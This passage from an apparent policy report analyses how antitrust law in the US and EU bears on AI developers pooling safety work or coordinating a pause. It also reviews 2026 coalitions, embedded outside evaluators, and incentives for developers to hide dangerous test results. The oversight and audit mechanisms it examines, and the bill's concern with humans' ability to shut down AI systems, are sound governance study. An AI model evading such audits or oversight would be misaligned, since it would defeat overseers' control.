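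Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts apply it in two main ways. They treat some kinds of agreement, such as agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without asking what effect the agreement had. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

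| Form of pooling | Exposure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-testing, incident reports, joint models for safety tests | Low | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason and uphold them |
| Common tests and technical standards | Low | A statute on joint research guarantees the rule of reason to many such projects |
| Exchanging release dates, prices or product plans | High | Rivals can use the information to compete less hard |
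| Assigning each developer its own sector | High | It divides the market |
| A minimum price to pay for safety research | High | It fixes prices |
| A joint pause or a cap on capabilities | High | It restricts output |

Testing a rival's unreleased model falls in between. The test itself may be harmless, but Felstead notes that access to such a model could let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. This is awkward for a coalition because access before release is one of the few things it can offer that outsiders cannot get.

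Felstead doubts that most honest safety cooperation would break the law, and thinks legal uncertainty is what deters it. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses. Suppose developers A and B would gain $8 million by sharing a test suite, but their lawyers see a 1 percent chance of losing a private suit over $300 million of harm. Tripled damages would be $900 million, so the expected cost is $9 million, which exceeds the gain from pooling.

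The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) reduces this risk. It guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies by the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss for those that notify the DOJ and FTC. In the example, the expected cost falls to $3 million and the suite is worth sharing again. But the guarantee covers joint ventures only for work under a contract, and the act excludes agreements that restrict output or allocate markets. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) adds that formal contracts often do not suit such fast-moving research. For example, an engineer who finds a flaw that rivals probably share may need to call them the same day.

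Even the rule of reason might not protect a pause, because courts applying it consider effects on competition, not safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected the public from unsafe work. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended a pause on the grounds that slowing the race makes it safer.

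### Four ways to arrange a pause

Felstead applies these rules to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and similar models. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work, and everyone resumes only after meeting certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

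| Version | What holds developers to it | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, since there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable, and perhaps illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Still substantial, but with a better case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | The government | None |

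Of the private versions, only the non-binding one carries little antitrust risk. The mutual auditor avoids a direct contract between rivals, but a failed test at one company would still stop work at another, and a court might treat that as a restriction of output. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor with objective tests would at least give the developers an argument in their defence.

OpenAI's charter shows how easily a unilateral promise can become an agreement between competitors. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the other project would presumably require that project's consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement under which one of them left the market.

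### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

Until December 2024, developers could consult the DOJ and FTC's 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. These included "safety zones", such as one for collaborators with no more than 20 percent of a market, though the largest AI developers would probably have exceeded that. The agencies then withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. By May 2026 they had opened an inquiry into new guidance, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, was among the commenters. In June, Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) responded to an essay in which Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

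On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
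- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of the risks above
- unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries

Developers could exchange information and assistance about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided they first gave the DOJ written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk, though an insubstantial part of the action could serve another purpose. The attorney general could still stop them by showing that their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall.

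The exclusive-purpose test may be hard to meet. A leading developer that pauses with its rivals makes the world safer and also keeps its lead, and a court would have to decide how much the second motive counted. Assistance under the bill includes hardware, data and staff, so developers could probably make some side payments in kind, but cash payments for lost sales look harder to defend.

The safeguards also apply less evenly than the sponsors' summary suggests. That summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that stays illegal. In the text of the U.S. Senate bill, that list limits only the exchange of information and assistance. The safeguards on coordinated delays are instead the notice and the purpose test. The DOJ would have to keep the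 notices secret, so a smaller developer would not learn from them that its larger rivals had agreed on a delay.

A narrow exemption also came close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had got it into the bill earlier in the year. It appears to have been dropped in later negotiations.

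In September, Amodei called for an intentional slowdown and for antitrust permission to coordinate it. Within days the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption while also lobbying for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and said that the president would set AI policy. Ferguson does not oppose all guidance on collaboration. Felstead notes that, as a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from the withdrawal of the old guidelines. The Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates that the administration later took a similar line to his remarks on exemptions. OpenAI has said that it needs no exemption.

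Ferguson objects that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption would let the existing ones stop competing. The earlier example, in which A and B write a safety standard that C cannot meet, is such a case. The objection is much weaker against cross-testing or incident reports, which do not restrict what anyone can sell.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Most of them also opposed a formal exemption, but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought developers had already shown they would not put safety first, and wanted regulation instead. At least one would have accepted an exemption.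 The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and gave no count of the answers, so the report is better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is among experts.

One panellist preferred guidance partly because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. That flexibility is also a drawback for a coalition, because developers who build a joint facility need the legal position to last as long as the facility. The agencies' withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines shows that it may not. Guidance also leaves private plaintiffs and state law untouched, which is one reason for legislation given in a Just Security article whose writers had advised the bill's sponsors. The article cites cybersecurity, where the agencies declared in April 2014 that antitrust should not be a roadblock to sharing information about threats. Companies remained uncertain,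 and Congress passed an exemption in December 2015.

It is hard to tell how far antitrust law is the real obstacle. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that, because of antitrust concerns, its members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often give the same explanation in private, though competition and personal rivalries may also play a part. But any developer can ask the DOJ for a business review, in which the department says whether it would currently sue over a proposed project. According to Felstead, no frontier developer seemed to have asked for one as of 2025. This does not prove that the fear is a pretext, because reviews can take months and the DOJ may decline to answer. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that companies "lose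 the excuse for staying silent" once they can coordinate without legal risk, and Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) quotes this argument in support of the bill.

### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void, so a developer could not enforce an unlawful agreement to pause in Europe either. It exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, share the benefit fairly with consumers, contain only indispensable restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. A coalition of all the frontier developers might not meet the last condition. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, and projects that limit output generally do not qualify.

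The EU's AI Act also makes some pooling less necessary. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and mitigate serious risks. As Felstead observes, this improves every developer's safety practices at the same time, and developers don't need an agreement with rivals to comply with a legal duty.

### When only one developer knows

Even a lawful, enforceable contract can fail if it depends on facts that only one party knows. Suppose a test suite costs $10 million. It is worth $8 million to a developer whose next model is close to a dangerous ability and $4 million to one whose model is not, and only the developer knows which value applies to it. Neither developer A nor developer B would build the suite alone. Together they should build it if at least one of them values it at $8 million, since their combined value is then at least $12 million. If both value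 it at $4 million, the total is below the suite's cost and they should not build it.

When both developers' values are known, a stable division of the cost always exists. If both values are 8, each pays 5. If A's is 8 and B's is 4, A can pay 6 and B 4. But suppose they must rely on each other's reports, and each value has a 90 percent chance of being high. If B reports honestly, a high-value A expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 from reporting honestly too. It expects 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from reporting 4, because B will usually report 8 and pay the larger share. B has the same incentive, and if both have high values but understate them, they will not build a suite that is worth 16 to them in total.

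Different payments would not solve this. Let p be the probability of a high value.

1. A low-value developer will not join at an expected loss. If the other has a high value, which happens with probability p, the two build the suite.
2. A high-value developer that imitated a low-value one would get the suite equally often and value it at 4 more. It could therefore expect at least 4p by lying, so honesty has to earn it at least 4p.
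3. Each developer has a high value with probability p, so the two together need an expected gain of at least 2 × p × 4p = 8p².
4. The suite yields 6 with probability p² and 2 with probability 2p(1 − p), which comes to 4p + 2p². This covers 8p² only if p is at most two-thirds.

They could build only when both report 8. Each would then have an incentive to report honestly, but they would lose the gain of 2 whenever one value was high and the other low.

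A better solution is for the developers to sign a contract before either knows its own value. They could agree that each pays 5 whenever at least one reports a value of 8. A high-value developer then expects to gain 3 by reporting honestly and 2.7 by lying, while a low-value one expects to lose 0.9 by reporting honestly and 1 by lying. When they sign, each expects to gain about 2.6. However, a developer that later learns its value is low will want to leave, so the contract works only if it is binding.

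Results in the general theory are similar. In 1978, Robert Wilson extended the core to players with private information. In his coarse core, a coalition can object to an allocation only on the basis of facts that are common knowledge among its members. In the fine core, members can first pool what they know. Wilson found that the coarse core is non-empty in standard exchange economies, while the fine core can be empty. Neither definition requires players to have a reason to report honestly, and Rajiv Vohra showed in 1999 that adding this requirement can empty the coarse core too. In the most encouraging result, from 2002, Françoise Forges, Jean-François Mertens and Vohra showed that a core that requires honest reporting is non-empty in almost all cases if players sign an agreement before they learn their private information and can pay one another in money. The three also found an exception.

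Developers would therefore do best to agree on terms for a generation of models before they start training it. Even then, each would already know roughly how its own research is going, so they could not negotiate in complete ignorance.

### What embedded evaluators can verify

Hiding a bad result is a more serious problem than understating a value. Suppose that reporting a dangerous test result would delay a release at a cost of $50 million. If a hidden result has a 10 percent chance of coming to light, the penalty for hiding it must be at least $500 million to make honesty worthwhile. An outsider with good access can raise that chance to 80 percent, at which point a penalty of $62.5 million is enough.

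In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out the terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope for each |
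| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. When METR assessed in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. METR could still publish its conclusion, but a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic could not have checked much of the reasoning behind it.

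The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with more than 100 signatories, sets a standard for such arrangements. Evaluators should be financially independent of the company, come from several organisations, and have the same access as its highly privileged employees. They should be able to speak directly to its board and be protected from retaliation, including loss of funding. Companies should be able to redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect a few critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Some of the signatories work for METR and Transluce, which now have such arrangements. These signatories have an interest in good terms, but they also know from experience where access tends to fall short.

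An embedded evaluator could check for a coalition whether a developer had run the tests it promised, disclosed the results, assigned the staff or stopped a training run. It would be less able to verify the values of 4 and 8 in the example, which depend partly on the developer's own plans.

METR works inside both companies, so it could serve as a mutual auditor. Neither company has bound itself to pause if METR finds a danger at the other. If METR published its findings, each company could decide for itself how to respond, with much less antitrust exposure than under an agreement. But the rival would see only the redacted version released to the public, and showing it more would again raise the problem of sharing sensitive information.

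### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Discovery is a deterrent only if it has consequences. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had released between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

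The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. A company that fixed the problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would therefore be counted as not responding. The true rate of inaction is probably lower than 86 percent, perhaps much lower, but coalition partners cannot rely on fixes they don't know about.

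Governments did little to fill the gap. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The study compares this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up. Developers could write similar duties into their own contract, such as a public reply to each serious finding within 30 days and a second test after the repair. A missed deadline is easy to prove, so a modest deposit might be enough to enforce the reply, but it would not guarantee that the repair works.

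## The coalitions AI developers have formed

AI developers have worked together on safety through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023. In 2026 three of them began planning a standards authority, and six companies made joint pledges to the White House. Each arrangement leaves out some frontier developers, and members seem to give up little by taking part.

### The Frontier Model Forum

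Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum as a non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's director gave to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, lists the same six members. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

*Membership* lists the conditions for joining the Frontier Model Forum. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and it must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety. It must also have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. These conditions therefore exclude careful developers that have only small models, as well as large developers that deny the risks.

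Membership is cheap for companies of this size. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members supplied all of the $3 million, they paid an average of $500,000 each.

The three-year term is the only published condition related to leaving, and the criteria mention no penalty for leaving early. If the founders accepted the same term, theirs ended in July 2026. They appear to have stayed, since all four, along with Amazon, publicly endorsed the method for rating jailbreaks described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026. Meta is not among the companies quoted, though this may not be significant. The Forum's survival is only weak evidence of its stability,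 because a member would save little by leaving.

The rating method combines four scores for each jailbreak: how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Without a common scale, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently and waste effort on less dangerous ones. Outsiders can also use the method, as well as the 18 issue briefs and five technical reports in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, so a developer can benefit from most of what the Forum writes without joining.

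### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's largest pool of money is the AI Safety Fund. The four founding companies set it up in October 2023 to pay for independent research, along with the philanthropic donors Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The fund has raised about $12 million. The annual report does not break the total down by donor, but the four companies contributed at most about $3 million each on average.

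The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in late 2025. That leaves at most $2.8 million, before administrative costs, which the fund earmarks for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, but the Forum has managed it directly since June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing.

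The AI Safety Fund's second round attracted more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, so roughly nine in ten went unfunded. Some of those may have been weak, but a larger fund could probably have supported more useful work.

Developers do not appear to publish their own safety spending, so the fund's share of the total is unknown. It is certainly small compared with their other costs. Anthropic's contract with Google, for at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, works out at about $50 million a day, and at that rate $12 million lasts about six hours. Safety staffing is a closer comparison. Anthropic moved 100 or more technical staff to alignment and related work in November 2026. If each costs $500,000 a year (an assumed figure), a year of their work costs more than four times as much as the fund has raised since 2023.

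The fund comes close to the public-good model, in which everyone benefits from each contribution and outsiders do best. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it whether or not their employer gave money. Amazon and Meta do not appear among the donors. This looks like free riding, but both joined the Forum after the founders had set up the fund, and perhaps nobody asked them to contribute.

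The philanthropists' money resembles the public grant that can hold a coalition together, but in the theory an outside funder pays the grant only if every member stays. There is no sign that these donors set such a condition, so their money may have funded more research without giving the companies more reason to stay.

### Sharing information inside the Forum

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Only members receive the information. Each supplies what it knows and bears its own costs.

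Sharing seems to have produced some gains. Before the agreement, the Forum notified researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements in members' safety, but doesn't say how many reports or repairs there were. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works.

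The agreement addresses the main threat to superadditivity, which is that a rival may profit from what it learns. Recipients may use shared information only for purposes such as testing models, strengthening safeguards and preparing for incidents. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear that it will disadvantage them or expose them to penalties. The limits on use should reduce that fear, but it would be hard to prove that a rival's engineers had used a report about a dangerous capability to build a better product.

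The Forum also warns lawmakers against requiring companies to report to a regulator everything they share with one another, because companies would then share less. It wants one channel for serious incidents, which a law might require companies to report, and another for near misses, which they would share voluntarily.

Restricting the information to members gives them a reason to stay. In the public-good model, a coalition of six identical developers is stable if no more than 70 percent of its benefits reach outsiders. But the Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members. Membership will be worth less if these companies receive reports without supplying any. If they have to reciprocate, they will in effect be members, but without paying dues.

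A second pool may soon form. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a plan led by Nvidia, the chip maker, for sharing threat data about AI agents. One supporter expects near misses to be the most valuable data, since an agent that tests a boundary and fails does not make the news. If the two pools stay separate, some of the gain from sharing will be lost. If every pair of companies that share data gains the same amount, a pool of six and a separate pool of four gain from 21 pairs (15 plus 6), whereas a single pool of ten gains from 45.

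### A standards authority without the government

金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so they cannot leave to escape its rules and still carry on their business.

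At first, the government seemed likely to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published that month, suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body of this kind. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order lacked enough support inside the administration. Both may be true, since the executives' opposition could have swayed officials. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first.

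OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

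As 李 describes the plan, the authority would:

- support tests by outside organisations before a model's release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does so, but some of the group doubted that CAISI had enough resources. Membership rules were also undecided, and the planners had not set out the authority's enforcement powers. The terms for paying and leaving presumably depend on both.

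If developers have no legal duty to join, the authority lacks the feature of FINRA that prevents free riding. A developer that failed an audit could resign. Members could still have a reason to stay if large customers or insurers insisted on the authority's approval, because a company that left would then lose business. That would make the coalition more stable, but it would also give the founders a way to gain at everyone else's expense.

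Meta and many developers of open models (those that anyone can download) were not expected to be covered at first. The standards could apply to their models later if the models passed a capability threshold, which the authority itself would set. Until then, these developers would avoid the cost of audits, but they might have no say in rules that could later bind them. An uncovered developer would be much less likely to lose customers if it could request an assessment at a reasonable price.

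The choice of leaders could affect how much outsiders trust the authority. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was among the people discussed for scientific adviser, though some of them had not yet been contacted. METR already evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, so if Barnes took the post, someone else would have to decide whether METR qualified as an auditor.

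### The White House accord

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting President Trump in September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Forum, are not on the list. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

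The accord had no dates until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the deadlines reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised | How easily outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Fairly easily, though not how much authority the team has |
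| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Easily, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Easily |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only with access to the company |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | Only if the company discloses it |

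The companies have not promised that the auditors will finish by any particular date, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

The signatories pool almost nothing. Each pays for its own team and auditor, and none has promised to show the others what its auditor finds. The accord therefore provides little evidence about superadditivity, but it is more useful as a test of whether developers keep promises that nobody can enforce. A company that drops out would annoy the White House and perhaps its own customers, but it would owe nothing. If all six meet the January deadlines, that will show political pressure can secure modest measures. It will show much less about whether the companies would keep a promise to pause, which would require a far greater sacrifice.

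*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that can be expected to prefer a voluntary approach.

Amazon and Microsoft have not clearly rejected safety commitments in general. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. In December 2026, Microsoft also joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and others in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten guidelines for "responsible development", according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Microsoft may have objected to the White House's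 terms, or it may not have taken part in the meeting.

Such agreements can replace part of a coalition, because CAISI can notice a flaw common to several companies without any of them showing a model to a rival. But the companies learn from one another's mistakes only if CAISI passes on what it finds.

### Objections to joining and replies to them

Zuckerberg and Huang have both questioned the need for further AI regulation. Yet Meta belongs to the Forum, and both their companies signed the White House accord soon after the plan for a public–private regulator stalled. They seem to object more to a body that could overrule them than to working with rivals. Their interests may also play a part, since Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and would probably lose sales if a regulator slowed AI development.

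Another objection is that common standards protect the companies that write them. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that the Standards Authority will raise a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. The initial exemption for such developers addresses part of this concern, but a developer about to cross the threshold would still face standards designed around the methods of three larger rivals. The founders could give developers near the threshold votes before the rules apply to them, or let an independent board set the threshold.

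Other critics think the industry should not police itself at all. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. A person who had worked on the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding an institution, whether or not it solves the problem. The small budgets of the Forum and the AI Safety Fund make this claim plausible.

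Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has defended joint work by comparing it to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Lehane considers collective safety more important than first getting an antitrust exemption. The comparison with aviation supports sharing information about accidents, but it is weaker support for an authority without government oversight, because airlines and aircraft makers also answer to regulators that can ground a plane.

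Congress may take this choice away from developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

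A developer that expects such a law may see little point in paying for a voluntary industry authority that a regulator could soon replace. But if the regulator is likely to copy existing standards, the developer has more reason to help write them, and more to lose if its rivals write them first.

### Where Chinese developers stand

No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, is helping to plan the Standards Authority or signed the White House accord. The Forum's published criteria do not exclude companies by country, but much of what its members share concerns foreign threats. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI, which hackers linked to their governments could then turn against the United States, and also noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had been accused of distilling American models. When the members work together to stop distillation,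 part of their gain comes at such a company's expense.

American law may also be an obstacle. Meserole asked for guidance on what companies can share under export controls and antitrust law. A company that is unsure what it may tell an American rival about a model's weaknesses will be even more cautious with a Chinese rival.

Shared safety research is still worthwhile for the other developers if Chinese developers do not take part. In the public-good model, four developers out of five do twice as well by cooperating as they would if everyone worked alone, although the fifth does better still. American companies would have more reason to insist on Chinese participation in a joint pause, because an outsider's progress could wipe out the benefit. Such a pause would probably require an agreement between governments. In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight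 of frontier AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards.

### Why the coalitions are partial

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are at the centre of the pattern.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority (planned) | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Founders | Planners | Signed | Signed |
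| Microsoft | Founder | Not a planner | Did not sign | Signed |
| Meta | Member | Not covered at first | Signed | Not among those named |
| Amazon | Member | Not a planner | Did not sign | Not among those named |
| Nvidia | Not a member | Not a planner | Signed | Signed |
| SpaceX | Not a member | Not a planner | Signed | Not among those named |

The limit of three in the public-good model depends on the model's assumed costs, so the fact that three companies are planning the Standards Authority does not confirm it. The companies also have other things in common that might explain their cooperation, such as models near the frontier and leaders who have publicly asked for standards.

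Free riding, the exclusion of rivals, or doubt that pooling is worth the trouble could each produce partial coalitions. Free riding explains the AI Safety Fund fairly well, because the research is useful to companies that do not pay for it. It is a poor explanation for the White House accord, since the signatories produce little that an outsider could use. Exclusion is a greater concern with the Standards Authority, whose planners will decide which models its rules cover. Either doubt about the gains or free riding among members would explain the Forum's small budget.

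The three explanations differ in what happens to an outsider when a coalition forms, and in how it would respond to an invitation.

| | Free riding | Exclusion | Doubt about the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's payoff when the coalition forms | Rises, as C's did from 3 to 12 when A and B published their tests | Falls, as the third developer's did from 5 to 2 when two merged their standards | Hardly changes |
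| Invited to join on the same terms as members | Declines | Accepts | Declines |
| Invited to receive the benefits free | Accepts | Accepts | Shows little interest |

The Forum could use its planned pilot with non-members to investigate whether they are free riding or doubt that the shared reports are useful. It could offer the reports to some companies unconditionally and to others only in return for reports of their own. If companies accepted the unconditional offer but refused the exchange, they would probably be free riding. If they ignored both offers, they would probably doubt that the reports were useful, although fear of legal trouble could have the same effect. Because so few frontier developers are outside the Forum, the pilot would provide a few case studies rather than a proper experiment.

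The Forum's existing records could also help, since it knows which companies have asked to join and why it turned any of them down. It could publish how many reports each member has supplied and how many repairs other members made as a result, without describing the flaws. If a member repaired ten flaws in a year because of others' reports, and finding each one itself would have cost $200,000, it would have saved $2 million, or four times the Forum's average revenue per member. Doubt about the gains would then be a poor reason for staying out.

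Evidence of exclusion would have to come from the market. If the Standards Authority begins work in 2027, researchers could compare the sales of developers inside and outside it before and after large customers start asking for its approval. A fall in outsiders' sales would not be enough to show exclusion, because customers might be leaving for safer products. Researchers would also need to know whether the outsiders had asked for an assessment, what it would have cost them, and whether their models had failed tests that the founders' models passed.
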